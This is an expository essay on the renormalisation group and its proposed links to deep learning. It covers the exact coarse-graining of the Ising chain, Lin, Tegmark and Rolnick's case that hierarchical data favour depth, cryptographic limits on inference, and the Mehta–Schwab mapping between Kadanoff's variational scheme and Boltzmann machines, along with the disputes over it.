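# The renormalisation group as a design principle for deep generative models, and why depth can be more efficient than shallowness

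## Renormalisation, depth and generative models: the ideas needed

The renormalisation group (RG) is a method from physics for describing a system at successively coarser scales and tracking how the parameters of the description change at each step. Leo Kadanoff proposed the basic picture for magnets in 1966. Kenneth Wilson won the 1982 Nobel Prize in Physics for turning it into a precise theory of how matter behaves near phase transitions, such as iron losing its magnetism at a certain temperature.

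Deep neural networks also work in successive steps, and physicists have explored this resemblance for over a decade. Some use RG to explain why a network with many layers can need fewer resources than one with few. Others use it to design generative models (programs that produce new images, sounds or molecules) that work out the broad outline before the detail. Judging these proposals requires some concepts from both fields.

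### Generative models and the size of networks

A generative model estimates a probability distribution p(x) over possible data x from examples, and generates new data by sampling from p. This is difficult because there are so many possibilities. A greyscale image with a million pixels, each taking one of 256 values, can take 256^1,000,000 forms, and almost all of them look like noise. Two common kinds of generative model start from noise and gradually turn it into data. As Masuki and Ashida (2026) explain in *Renormalization Group Flow Matching for Scalable Local Generative Modeling*, a diffusion model learns to reverse a random process that gradually turns data into noise. Flow matching trains a network to assign a velocity to every configuration at every moment, and a deterministic equation uses these velocities to turn noise into data.

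The networks are chains of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of adjustable weights, adds adjustable constants and passes the results through a fixed nonlinear function. Depth is the number of layers, and width is the number of units, or neurons, in a layer. A shallow network has one or two hidden layers, meaning layers between input and output.

Universal approximation theorems guarantee that a network with one hidden layer can, in principle, approximate any smooth function as closely as one likes if the layer is wide enough, but they put no limit on the width. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2017), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, show how large the network may need to be by counting Boolean functions. A Boolean function of n bits assigns a 0 or a 1 to each of the 2^n possible inputs, so there are 2^(2^n) such functions, which is 256 for three bits and over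 four billion for five. A description k bits long can distinguish at most 2^k functions, so specifying a typical function of n bits takes about 2^n bits. For n above 260, that exceeds the number of atoms in the universe (about 10^78).

The count applies to deep networks as much as to shallow ones. No architecture of practical size can represent a typical function, so neural networks must succeed partly because of the functions people ask them to compute. Lin and colleagues separate what a network can express from how many neurons and weights it needs (efficiency) and how readily training finds good weights (learnability). Universal approximation settles only what a network can express, so any case for depth has to rest on efficiency or learnability.

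### Hamiltonians and coarse-graining

Physicists usually describe a probability distribution by its Hamiltonian, or energy function, defined here as H(x) = −ln p(x), up to a constant. More probable configurations have lower energy. The logarithm turns products into sums, so the Hamiltonian of a distribution shaped by many small influences is a sum of many small terms. Each term has a coefficient, called a coupling, that measures its strength.

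Structure in the data reduces the number of terms. Lin and colleagues consider n successive air-pressure readings from a microphone. If the Hamiltonian contains nothing beyond squares of readings and products of two readings, the number of coefficients grows as n². Locality, the property that each variable depends directly only on its near neighbours, removes the products of distant readings, so the number grows in proportion to n. If the same rule also holds at every moment, three coefficients are enough for a recording of any length. Real data may lack this structure. Bény (2013), in *Deep learning and the renormalization group*, an early comparison of the two fields, thought it unlikely that a local Hamiltonian generates the images used in recognition tasks.

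Each step of the RG procedure consists of coarse-graining followed by rescaling. In the block version, one divides a grid of pixels into squares of, say, two by two, replaces each square by its average, and then shrinks the picture so that the distance between blocks becomes the new unit of length. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) describes the step in these terms and points out that one must first choose a notion of scale. For a photograph, distance across the image is the obvious choice. For a text, or for the activity inside a network, there are several candidates and no agreement on which to use.

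The coarse picture has its own probability distribution, and so its own Hamiltonian and couplings. Repeating the coarse-graining step moves the couplings through the space of possible values, which physicists call the RG flow. A fixed point is a set of couplings that the step leaves unchanged. Near a fixed point, relevant terms of the Hamiltonian grow under repeated coarse-graining, irrelevant terms shrink, and marginal terms do neither, to a first approximation.

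A toy model of images from Lin and colleagues puts numbers on this. Its Hamiltonian has a coefficient y₀ for the square of the brightness, y₁ for the square of its gradient, and y₂, y₃ and so on for higher derivatives, which respond to ever finer wiggles. Averaging over blocks of b × b pixels multiplies yᵢ by b^(2−2i). With b = 2, one step multiplies y₀ by 4, leaves y₁ alone, and divides y₂ by 4 and y₃ by 16. Five steps reduce y₂ by a factor of 1,024. Anyone who cares only about the large-scale look of these images can therefore keep the first two coefficients and drop the rest. (Lin and colleagues count y₁ as relevant; by the strict definition it is marginal.)

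### A worked example: the Ising chain

The one-dimensional Ising model is the standard case in which every step can be done by hand. It is a long row of spins s₁, s₂, s₃, …, each equal to +1 or −1, and the probability of a configuration is proportional to exp[J(s₁s₂ + s₂s₃ + …)]. The larger the coupling J, which here absorbs the temperature, the more likely neighbouring spins are to agree. At J = 0 the spins are independent coin tosses.

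To coarse-grain the chain, sum out every second spin: add together the probabilities of all configurations that share the same remaining spins. The spin s₂ appears in only two factors, exp(Js₁s₂) and exp(Js₂s₃). An identity in Levy's graduate textbook *From Qubit to Qubit* (2026) makes the sum short. Because a product of two spins is always +1 or −1,

exp(Js₁s₂) = cosh J × (1 + s₁s₂ tanh J).

Write t for tanh J. Leaving aside the constant cosh J, and using s₂² = 1, the two factors multiply out to

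(1 + ts₁s₂)(1 + ts₂s₃) = 1 + ts₁s₂ + ts₂s₃ + t²s₁s₃.

Adding the cases s₂ = +1 and s₂ = −1 cancels the two middle terms and leaves 2(1 + t²s₁s₃). This is the original expression again, now linking s₁ directly to s₃, with t² where t used to be. The new coupling J′ therefore obeys

tanh J′ = (tanh J)².

Singh and Singh (2024) reach the same rule in *Real Space Renormalization Group for One-Dimensional Ising Chains* by treating s₁ = s₃ and s₁ = −s₃ as separate cases. Starting from J = 1, the rule gives the following sequence. The correlation length in the last column is the distance, in units of the current spacing, over which the correlation between spins falls by a factor of e (about 2.7).

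| Steps taken | Spacing between spins | J | Neighbours that agree | Correlation length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 88% | 3.67 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.66 | 79% | 1.84 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.35 | 67% | 0.92 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.11 | 56% | 0.46 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.01 | 51% | 0.23 |

Every row describes an Ising chain with a single coupling between neighbours. *Thermodynamics and Feature Extraction by Machine Learning* (2018) notes that the step is exact, adds no new kind of term and halves the correlation length. But the data look quite different from row to row. Runs of equal spins average more than eight spins in the original chain and 2.3 after three steps, compared with 2 for coin tosses.

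The statistics stay the same only if t = t², which means t = 0 (J = 0, no order) or t = 1 (J = ∞, all spins equal). A chain with J between these values becomes more disordered with each step, but slowly while J is large. Each step then subtracts only about 0.35 from J, so a chain that starts at J = 10 needs nearly thirty steps to lose its order.

### Form invariance, scale invariance and universality

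The Ising chain illustrates the difference between form invariance and scale invariance. Form invariance means that the coarse description has the same functional form as the fine one, though its parameters can change. Scale invariance is the stronger condition that coarse-graining and rescaling leave the statistics unchanged. The chain is form invariant at every value of J but scale invariant only at the two extremes. Lin and colleagues require form invariance in their working definition of RG, but this alone does not make data look alike at every scale.

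Outside a few special models, form invariance is an approximation that the physicist imposes and has to justify. On a square grid each spin has four neighbours, and summing it out couples all four to one another. According to Levy, this produces couplings between next-nearest neighbours, couplings among four spins, and infinitely many couplings of higher order. In *Interplay Between Approximation Theory and Renormalization Group* (2021), a single step doubles the number of couplings, and the calculation neglects the additional terms on the assumption that the Hamiltonian keeps its form near a fixed point.

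The square grid has a fixed point that is neither complete order nor complete disorder. At J = ½ ln(1 + √2), about 0.44, the correlation length becomes infinite. Correlations at long distances r then fall off as r^(−1/4), a power law with no characteristic length, so the system is scale invariant at large scales. The two relevant quantities there are the departure from the critical temperature and the strength of any external magnetic field. Doubling the scale multiplies the first by 2 and the second by about 3.7, while the influence of all other details of the material dies away.

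This dying away accounts for universality in the physicist's sense, where systems with different small-scale details share the same large-scale behaviour. Levy explains that a magnet and a fluid, though microscopically different, can obey identical power laws near their critical points because the exponents depend only on symmetry and the number of spatial dimensions. Machine learning uses the word differently. Universal approximation concerns what a wide enough network can compute. A universal generative model would be a single model form able to generate and explain any kind of data, which is a much stronger claim than that different systems share large-scale behaviour.

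### Running the procedure backwards

Coarse-graining discards information, since many fine configurations lead to the same coarse one. As Bény remarks, the renormalisation group is therefore rarely a group in the mathematical sense, which requires every operation to have an inverse.

A coarse picture does determine a probability distribution over fine pictures, and for the Ising chain we can write it down. We start with a sample from the chain with J = 0.66 and insert a new spin into each gap. If the two neighbouring spins disagree, the new spin takes either value with equal probability. If they agree, it takes their common value with probability e²/(e² + e⁻²), about 98%, and the opposite value otherwise. The result is an exact sample from the chain with J = 1. It will almost certainly differ from the original fine configuration, but a generator doesn't need to recover that configuration.

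Nobody knows the rule for filling in the fine detail of a photograph, so the generator has to learn the conditional distribution of that detail given the coarse picture. *Application of deep neural networks for computing the renormalization group flow* (2025) handles one such step on a grid. It joins each coarse value to independent noise values, three in two dimensions, and trains a network to turn the combination into a configuration with twice the resolution. The survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) covers several related methods, including models that learn conditional probabilities for the detail at one scale after another. Masuki and Ashida design the coarse-graining so that the detail it discards is Gaussian noise with a known distribution. Their generator can sample that noise without learning anything, so the network only has to learn the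 remaining structure.

### Four claims

Researchers have used these ideas to support four claims, any of which could be true without the others. For instance, depth could help with hierarchical data even if no trained network performs anything like renormalisation.

1. Hierarchical data favour depth. Lin and colleagues argue that data commonly arise through a sequence of simpler random steps, from abstract causes to raw observations, and that a network can infer the causes efficiently by undoing those steps one at a time.
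2. Deep networks carry out renormalisation. Mehta and Schwab (2014), in *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning*, base this on a correspondence between one of Kadanoff's schemes and stacks of Boltzmann machines, an early type of generative network.
3. Designers should build generators as reversed renormalisation, with the coarse structure first and the detail drawn conditionally on it. Masuki and Ashida use RG explicitly as a design principle of this kind.
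4. Scale-free models can be universal: a model that works in the same way at every scale could generate and explain any kind of data.

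## The argument that hierarchical data favour deep networks

Networks of practical size can represent almost none of the possible functions, yet they classify photographs well. To explain this, Lin and colleagues first argue that the Hamiltonians that arise in practice need few parameters, so even a shallow network can compute them. They call this "cheap learning". They then turn to hierarchical data to explain why depth helps.

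### Cheap learning

Suppose a network has to name the animal y in an image x. Bayes' theorem expresses the probability of the animal given the image through the probability of the image given the animal:

p(y|x) = exp[−H_y(x) − μ_y] / N(x).

Here H_y(x) = −ln p(x|y) is the Hamiltonian for images of animal y, μ_y = −ln p(y) reflects how common the animal is, and N(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. A standard final layer, the softmax, exponentiates and normalises its inputs as the formula requires, so the rest of the network only has to compute one Hamiltonian per animal.

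A polynomial Hamiltonian can be computed with additions and multiplications, and four neurons are enough to multiply two numbers. For any smooth nonlinear function σ whose second derivative at zero, σ₂, is not zero, σ(z) + σ(−z) is approximately a constant plus σ₂z² when z is small. Subtracting its value at z = u − v from its value at z = u + v therefore gives approximately 4σ₂uv. Shrinking the inputs and enlarging the output makes the error arbitrarily small, so greater accuracy requires larger weights but no extra neurons.

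The network's size then depends on the number of terms in the polynomial. A general polynomial of degree d in n variables has (n + d)!/(n! d!) coefficients, which soon becomes unmanageable. Lin and colleagues point to three properties that reduce this number: low order, locality and symmetry. Order is often low because Hamiltonians in physics usually have degree 2 to 4, and the central limit theorem makes many other distributions roughly Gaussian, which means degree 2. In their microphone example, the exact counts for n readings are as follows.

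| Assumption added | Coefficients | For 1,000 readings |
|---|---|---|
| Degree at most 2 | (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 | 501,501 |
| Only neighbouring readings interact | 3n | 3,000 |
| The same rule holds at every moment | 4 | 4 |

(Lin and colleagues give 2n and 3 for the last two rows because they leave out terms linear in a single reading. Measuring pressure from its average removes those terms.)

At four neurons per multiplication, the local Hamiltonian for 1,000 readings takes about 8,000 neurons, compared with two million if every pair of readings interacts. All of these neurons fit in a single hidden layer. This argument therefore explains why networks can be small, but gives no reason to make them deep.

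Lin and colleagues say that one has to decide case by case whether real data have these properties. They warn that if one generates data from a simple Hamiltonian, such as the Ising model's, and then discards some of the variables, the rest generally have a complicated distribution. Observing some arbitrary function of the variables has the same effect. A photograph does both, since it records a projection of a scene and leaves out nearly everything about the objects in it.

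Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, doubt that image classifiers compute simple functions. They converted a standard collection of handwritten digits to black and white and measured how often two pixels a fixed distance and direction apart are both white. They then did the same for sets of three pixels, and these statistics separated the digits clearly better. A Hamiltonian of degree 2 cannot represent this additional information, because averages and two-point correlations determine a Gaussian distribution completely. However, they compared the statistics by inspecting plots for one simple dataset, and the result does not rule out Hamiltonians of degree 3 or 4.

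### Undoing a hierarchy step by step

The case for depth starts from how data come about. Lin and colleagues describe the process as a Markov chain, a sequence in which each state depends only on the one before. An abstract cause y₀ leads to y₁, which leads to y₂, and so on down to the observed data yₙ. Let pᵢ be the list of probabilities of all possible values of yᵢ. Each step multiplies this list by a matrix Mᵢ of transition probabilities, so

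pₙ = Mₙ … M₂ M₁ p₀.

Lin and colleagues' best example is the Planck satellite's measurement of the microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. A few cosmological parameters determine a power spectrum, which gives the strength of density variations at each length scale. The spectrum governs the pattern of radiation on the sky, our galaxy adds radio noise, and the telescope adds more. Cosmologists have found near-perfect methods for reversing each step, and Lin and colleagues report how the number of operations each method needs grows with the size of its input. Combining those growth rates with the sizes of the datasets gives a rough count for each step, ignoring constant factors.

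| Level | Content | Size | Operations to recover it from the level below |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₀ | Cosmological parameters | 10 | 10¹² |
| y₁ | Power spectrum | 10⁴ | 10¹⁶ |
| y₂ | Map of the microwave background | 10⁸ | 3 × 10¹³ |
| y₃ | Sky maps at several frequencies | 10⁹ | 10¹² |
| y₄ | Telescope readings | 10¹² | |

The number of operations needed to extract the parameters from the power spectrum grows as the cube of the input size. A method with that growth rate would take 10³⁶ operations if applied directly to the 10¹² telescope readings. The extraction is feasible because the earlier steps have reduced those readings to 10⁴ numbers.

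One might worry that working in stages throws away evidence that a later stage needs. The theorem at the centre of the argument (their Theorem 2) rules this out. It uses the idea of a sufficient statistic, a summary T(x) of the data that keeps everything they say about the quantity to be inferred, so that P(y|x) = P(y|T(x)). A minimal sufficient statistic is the most compressed one: anyone who has any other sufficient statistic can compute it from that. Let Tᵢ be a minimal sufficient statistic of the data yₙ for the level yᵢ. The theorem states that there is a function fᵢ with

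Tᵢ = fᵢ(Tᵢ₊₁).

A good enough summary at one level contains everything required at the next level up, so there is no need to go back to the raw data.

The proof is short. In a Markov chain, yₙ depends on yᵢ only by way of yᵢ₊₁, so P(yₙ|yᵢ, yᵢ₊₁) = P(yₙ|yᵢ₊₁). Bayes' theorem gives

P(yᵢ|yᵢ₊₁, yₙ) = P(yₙ|yᵢ, yᵢ₊₁) P(yᵢ|yᵢ₊₁) / P(yₙ|yᵢ₊₁) = P(yᵢ|yᵢ₊₁).

The chain is therefore Markov in the backward direction too: once we know yᵢ₊₁, the data yₙ tell us nothing more about yᵢ. Now sum over all the values that yᵢ₊₁ could have:

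P(yᵢ|yₙ) = Σ P(yᵢ|yᵢ₊₁) P(yᵢ₊₁|yₙ) = Σ P(yᵢ|yᵢ₊₁) P(yᵢ₊₁|Tᵢ₊₁).

The right-hand side depends on the data only through Tᵢ₊₁, so Tᵢ₊₁ is a sufficient statistic for yᵢ as well. Since Tᵢ is minimal, it is a function of Tᵢ₊₁, and that function is fᵢ.

Applying the theorem at every level gives the corollary. The optimal inference about the original cause is a composition of steps,

P(y₀|yₙ) = g(f₀(f₁(… fₙ₋₂(Tₙ₋₁(yₙ)) …))),

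where g reads off the probabilities of y₀ from T₀. The inference has the same layered structure as the process that produced the data, and a deep network can devote one or more layers to each step.

### A chain with three observed bits

A small example illustrates the theorem. Let y₀ be a fair coin toss, 0 or 1. Copy it to y₁ with a 10% chance of error, then copy y₁ three times, each time with a 20% chance of error. Suppose we observe the three copies as 1, 1, 0.

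The probability of this observation is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 if y₁ = 1, and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 if y₁ = 0. Both values of y₁ were equally likely beforehand, so

P(y₁ = 1) = 0.128 / (0.128 + 0.032) = 0.8.

The next step up needs only this number. The cause y₀ equals 1 with probability 0.9 if y₁ = 1, and with probability 0.1 if y₁ = 0, which gives

P(y₀ = 1) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

The order of the observed bits made no difference, so the number of ones is a sufficient statistic. Counting the ones reduces eight possible observations to four. With a thousand copies instead of three, it would reduce 2^1,000 possible observations to 1,001, and the step from y₁ to y₀ would not change. More copies would make y₁ almost certain, but they could not raise the probability that y₀ = 1 above 0.9, because information lost in the first copying step cannot be recovered.

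The example also shows a gap in the case for depth. If p stands for P(y₁ = 1), the second step is the formula 0.1 + 0.8p, which a network can merge into the first step with no extra computation. The theorem shows that the inference splits into steps, but not whether merging them requires a larger network. Lin and colleagues address that with separate results about particular functions, such as their proof that a single hidden layer needs 2ⁿ neurons to multiply n numbers.

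### Generators and classifiers

A generator and a classifier use the hierarchy in opposite directions. A generator copies the forward steps: it draws y₀, then y₁ given y₀, and continues down to the data. The theorem has no bearing on this, since the forward steps are simple by assumption. A classifier has to reverse the steps, and the functions fᵢ belong to this direction. (Lin and colleagues are not consistent here. When they turn to the cost of shallow networks, they describe p(x|y), a forward quantity, as a composition of the fᵢ.)

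Sampling is also much easier than calculating a probability. To produce three bits from y₀ = 1, a generator needs one random value of y₁ and three random copying errors. To find the probability that y₀ = 1 leads to 1, 1, 0, one must sum over both values of y₁: 0.9 × 0.128 + 0.1 × 0.032 = 0.118. With 260 hidden bits instead of one, the sum would have more terms than there are atoms in the universe. The proof of Theorem 2 contains the same kind of sum. A compact recipe for making data therefore does not by itself give a practical way to interpret them, although Lin and colleagues rely on such recipes a good deal. They observe, for example, that the 32 parameters of the standard model of particle physics in principle define the probability of every megapixel image of a galaxy.

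### The toy model of images

Exact sufficient statistics are often hard to calculate, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, and a network may do better to give up a little information for a much simpler Hamiltonian. They regard renormalisation as a special case of this trade. Their illustration is the toy model of images from the previous section, whose Hamiltonian is

H = ∫ [y₀φ² + y₁(∇φ)² + y₂(∇²φ)² + …] d²r,

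where φ is the brightness at each point r of the image. (The letters yᵢ now stand for coefficients instead of levels in a hierarchy.)

Recall that averaging over blocks of b × b pixels changes the coefficients to

yᵢ′ = b^(2−2i) yᵢ.

This rule follows from counting lengths. After averaging, the block is the new unit of length. Each new unit of area covers b² old ones, which contributes a factor of b². Each derivative measures change per unit of length, so it contributes a factor of 1/b, and the term with coefficient yᵢ contains 2i derivatives. With b = 16, y₀ becomes 256 times larger, y₁ stays the same, y₂ becomes 256 times smaller and y₃ becomes about 65,000 times smaller.

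The formula makes the higher coefficients decay as a power of b, not exponentially with b as Lin and colleagues write. Doubling the block size always divides y₂ by four. The decay is exponential only in the number of steps. For example, four successive averagings over 2 × 2 blocks amount to b = 16 and divide y₂ by four each time.

A network given only the averaged image can ignore all but the first few coefficients, so a network of bounded size can do a computation that might otherwise have needed an arbitrarily large one. This works only if the classes differ in those first coefficients. If two kinds of image differ only in y₂, for instance in their fine texture, the averaging removes most of what distinguishes them. Lin and colleagues conclude that renormalisation makes sense only once someone has specified which features matter, and they disagree with Mehta and Schwab on this point.

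The toy model gives less support for depth than it may seem to. Averaging is linear, so four averagings over 2 × 2 blocks give the same result as one averaging over 16 × 16 blocks, which a single layer can carry out. The model is also a poor description of photographs. Its Hamiltonian is quadratic, so its images are Gaussian and remain so after any amount of averaging. Batterman and Woodward cite photographs of woodland that Ruderman and Bialek analysed in the 1990s. Extreme contrasts were more common in these photographs than in a Gaussian distribution, and the distribution kept its shape when Ruderman and Bialek averaged over blocks of up to 32 × 32 pixels. Such contrasts are produced by objects with sharp edges, which the toy model does not include.

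### Easy forwards, hard backwards

Theorem 2 shows that the functions fᵢ exist. The argument for deep networks also requires them to be efficient to compute, but Lin and colleagues say only that it is "plausible" that networks can implement each step efficiently. Their reasons concern the forward steps.

Cryptography supplies counterexamples, assuming that one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to invert; multiplying two large prime numbers is a standard candidate. In *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable*, Gupta, Jalal and colleagues (2024) start from a dataset of pairs, each containing a random string of bits s and its image f(s) under a one-way function f. Such pairs are quick to generate, but finding an s that fits a given f(s) is infeasible. In the terms of Theorem 2, y₀ is s and y₁ is f(s), and the optimal f₀ exists but no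 practical network computes it.

Gupta and colleagues then adapt the example to diffusion models. They encode each bit of f(s) in a number that lies either on the points of a very fine grid or halfway between them. A little blurring erases the difference, so at high noise levels the data look like simple Gaussians. A network of moderate size can learn this distribution well enough to generate samples from it quickly. Yet every algorithm for inferring s from the encoded f(s) takes time that grows faster than any fixed power of the input size. Making each forward step simple would not remove this difficulty, because many candidate one-way functions need only circuits of constant depth.

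There is no reason to expect natural data to be encrypted, so these examples limit the theorem but tell us little about photographs. Generative networks are a closer match because they produce images layer by layer. In *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time*, Lei, Jalal and colleagues (2019) studied when one can recover the hidden input of such a network from its output, using networks with the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Reversing a single layer is a linear programming problem, which computers solve efficiently. With only two layers and an input of bits, deciding whether any input produces a given output is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

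The difficulty is that each zero replaces a negative number of unknown size. Many different inputs to a layer can therefore produce the same output, and an algorithm that picks one may find that the previous layer could not have produced it. Theorem 2 avoids this only because its statistics cover all the possibilities at once. Lei and colleagues also find that step-by-step reversal works when the weights are random and each layer is at least 2.1 times as wide as the one before. About half the outputs are then positive, which almost always leaves enough equations to determine the layer's input uniquely, so any number of layers can be solved one after another in polynomial time.

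Hierarchical data can take little computation to interpret, as in the Planck analysis and these random networks, but hierarchy alone does not ensure this. In the random networks, inference is easy because each layer's output retains enough information about its input for the next stage of the inference.

### How much the premise excludes

The other weak point is the use of a Markov chain. If a step depends on earlier history as well as the present state, Lin and colleagues recommend redefining the state to include that history, but this makes every process a Markov chain. Any distribution over images, for example, can be written as a Markov chain that adds one pixel at a time and whose state is all the pixels so far. Each step draws a single number, but the rule for drawing it may need astronomically many parameters. Lin and colleagues concede that the Markov description of a dataset may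 be inefficient. The argument therefore depends on the steps being simple, which the Markov property does not guarantee.

Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep – but Not Shallow – Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality*, require something more definite, which they call hierarchical locality. A function of eight variables has this property if, for example, one can write it as

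h₃(h₂₁(h₁₁(x₁, x₂), h₁₂(x₃, x₄)), h₂₂(h₁₃(x₅, x₆), h₁₄(x₇, x₈))),

where each of the seven component functions takes only two inputs. The steps fᵢ of Theorem 2 may each depend on every variable at once. Poggio and colleagues therefore state that their own theorems on the advantage of depth, which assume hierarchical locality, cannot support the argument from inverted Markov chains.

Poggio and colleagues also question whether the explanation lies in physics. Local laws of nature do not ensure that the data they produce are easy to analyse, because even simple local rules can support any computation. In the Game of Life, for example, each cell lives or dies according to its immediate neighbours, yet suitable starting patterns can carry out any computation. The function that a network has to compute also depends on the question someone asks about the image. Poggio and colleagues conjecture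 that many such questions break down into local steps because the human brain, with its limited wiring, is suited to questions of that kind. They admit that neither this idea nor the appeal to physics is rigorous.

In *Position: A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity*, Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) prove, without relying on physics, that any function a computer can evaluate in polynomial time is a composition of polynomially many steps, each with only a few inputs. The proof translates the program into a circuit of simple logic gates. A deep network can copy the circuit, so whenever a practical program for interpreting the data exists, a deep network of manageable size exists too, whether or not the data came from a hierarchy. Depth cannot help where no practical program exists, as with inverting a one-way function, because a network of manageable size would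 itself be such a program.

This gives deep networks a firmer foundation than the Markov chain does, but it isn't specific to hierarchical data, and it leaves open whether training can find the right network. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 theorem that, if one-way functions exist, no efficient method can learn every such function from examples of its inputs and outputs. Hierarchical data might be an easier case, but proofs have come slowly. Mossel (2016), in *Deep Learning and Hierarchical Generative Models*, noted that for each hierarchical model then in use, researchers had proved neither that efficient learning is possible nor that it requires depth. He proposed a family of models for which he could prove both. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) still calls it a common heuristic that deep networks succeed by exploiting hidden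 hierarchy, and notes that most theoretical results concern networks of two or three layers, data without structure, or both.

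## The claim that deep networks carry out renormalisation

The argument from hierarchical data does not establish what trained networks do. Mehta and Schwab suggest that these networks carry out renormalisation without being designed to. They support this with the mapping between Kadanoff's scheme and Boltzmann machines, and with an experiment in which training produced block-like connections.

### Kadanoff's hidden spins

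Few systems allow an exact RG step like that of the Ising chain. Kadanoff's variational scheme, which dates from the 1970s, is an approximate method for the others. It starts with spins v whose Hamiltonian is H(v) and adds a smaller set of hidden spins h to serve as the coarse description. A function T(v, h) with adjustable parameters links the two sets. Summing over all configurations of the original spins gives the Hamiltonian of the hidden ones:

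exp[−H_RG(h)] = Σ_v exp[T(v, h) − H(v)].

The step is exact if T obeys the "trace condition"

Σ_h exp[T(v, h)] = 1 for every v.

In that case exp T is the conditional probability of the hidden spins given the original ones, and adding the hidden spins leaves the distribution of the original ones unchanged. For example, with blocks of three by three spins, exp T could equal 1 when every hidden spin agrees with the majority of its block, and 0 otherwise.

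Physicists can rarely carry out a step exactly, so they choose the parameters that bring the free energies of the two descriptions as close together as possible. The free energy is −ln Z, where Z is the sum of exp(−H) over all configurations.

A restricted Boltzmann machine also has visible units v and hidden units h, each equal to +1 or −1. The probability of a joint configuration is proportional to exp[−E(v, h)], with the energy

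E(v, h) = Σ b_j h_j + Σ v_i w_ij h_j + Σ c_i v_i.

The machine is "restricted" because the weights w_ij link only units in different layers. Training adjusts w, b and c to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution P of the data and the distribution p of the machine's visible units, Σ_v P(v) ln[P(v)/p(v)]. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. In a stack, the hidden values that one machine assigns to the data become the training data for the next, much as the hidden spins of one RG step are the starting point for the next.

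### What "exact" means

Mehta and Schwab connect the two procedures by setting

T(v, h) = −E(v, h) + H(v),

where H is the Hamiltonian of the data. In Kadanoff's formula H(v) then cancels, leaving the sum of exp[−E(v, h)] over v. Apart from normalisation, this is the machine's distribution for its hidden units. The coarse spins and the hidden units therefore have the same Hamiltonian. If H_RBM(v) is the Hamiltonian of the machine's visible units, it also follows that

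exp T(v, h) = p(h|v) exp[H(v) − H_RBM(v)].

When the machine reproduces the data perfectly, the last factor is 1 and T satisfies the trace condition. A perfectly trained machine is therefore an exact RG step in Kadanoff's sense. The derivation does not depend on the form of E, so it covers every kind of Boltzmann machine.

The word "exact" in the title of the 2014 paper describes this algebra. Since T is defined in terms of E, the two Hamiltonians agree for any weights, including random ones. The trace condition requires a perfect fit, which training rarely achieves. When the fit is imperfect, the two procedures differ, because Kadanoff's scheme minimises a difference in free energy and training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence. These targets are very different, since adding a constant to E changes the free energy but not the probabilities, and a suitable constant makes the free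 energies match whatever the weights are. Mehta and Schwab note that the two approaches use "distinct variational approximation schemes".

Even a perfect fit need not be a coarse-graining. De Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and Cheng (2020) point out in *Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?* that the equations of the mapping constrain only the marginal distributions of the visible and hidden spins. The product of these marginals therefore satisfies the same equations, although its hidden spins carry no information about the visible ones.

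A restricted Boltzmann machine cannot fit correlated data in that way, since its visible units influence one another only through the hidden ones. But it can fit the data perfectly without coarse-graining them. For example, the Ising model on a 40 × 40 grid with opposite edges joined and J = 0.408 has 3,200 pairs of neighbours. A machine can represent it with one hidden unit for each pair, connected to both spins with strength 0.728. Summing out a hidden unit, as in the calculation for the Ising chain, leaves a coupling between its two spins with tanh J = (tanh 0.728)², which gives J = 0.408. This machine reproduces the Ising model exactly and obeys the trace condition, but it has twice as many hidden units as visible ones, and each represents a single pair of neighbours. Renormalisation requires fewer hidden units, which Mehta and Schwab assume, and a reason for those units to keep the large-scale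 structure, which the mapping does not provide.

### Blocks that emerged in training

Mehta and Schwab's experiment provides more direct evidence. They trained a stack with layers of 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 units on samples from this same 40 × 40 Ising model. The main text gives the number of samples as 20,000, but the appendix gives 40,000. Their coupling of 0.408 is weaker than the critical value of 0.4407 (printed in the paper as 0.4352), so the samples came from about 8% above the critical temperature, where the correlation length is roughly 7.5 grid spacings.

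Any unit could connect to any unit in the next layer, and the design did not specify which spins were neighbours. Mehta and Schwab added an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values and pushes most weights towards zero. They multiplied the weight matrices of successive layers to find which visible spins influence each hidden unit. Each hidden unit depended on a compact patch of the grid. Patches within a layer were about the same size, and they grew from layer to layer, as Kadanoff's blocks do. The 25 units of the top layer were enough to reconstruct the broad features of individual samples.

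The penalty explains why there are few connections but not where they are, so the network must have learned the geometry of the grid from the data. This is the best evidence in the paper, but it is not specific to renormalisation. A unit that can summarise only a few spins does best with strongly correlated ones, which in the Ising model are neighbours, so any compact summary would probably use local patches. RG also predicts how the couplings change from one layer to the next. Iso, Shiba and Yokoo (2018) point out in *Scale-invariant Feature Extraction of Neural Network and Renormalization Group Flow* that Mehta and Schwab did not show that the trained weights produce such a flow.

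### The dispute over free energy

Lin and colleagues rejected the mapping. In the first version of their paper, Lin and Tegmark objected that two distributions can have the same free energy and still differ, and they constructed a family of examples. The simplest has one visible spin, v, and one hidden spin, h. H = 0 for both values of v, so each has a probability of 50% and Z = 2. If exp T is 3/4 for v = +1 and 1/4 for v = −1, whatever the value of h, then its sum over the four joint configurations is 3/4 + 3/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 2, and the free energy is unchanged. But the probability of v = +1 rises from 50% to 75%.

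In their reply, *Comment on "Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?"*, Schwab and Mehta (2016) agree that equal free energies are not enough but deny that the mapping ever relied on them. The mapping relies on the trace condition, which the counterexample violates because summing exp T over h gives 1.5 for one value of v and 0.5 for the other. They also acknowledge an error in the 2014 paper that may have caused the misunderstanding. One formula stated that the trace condition and equal free energies imply each other, but only the first implies the second.

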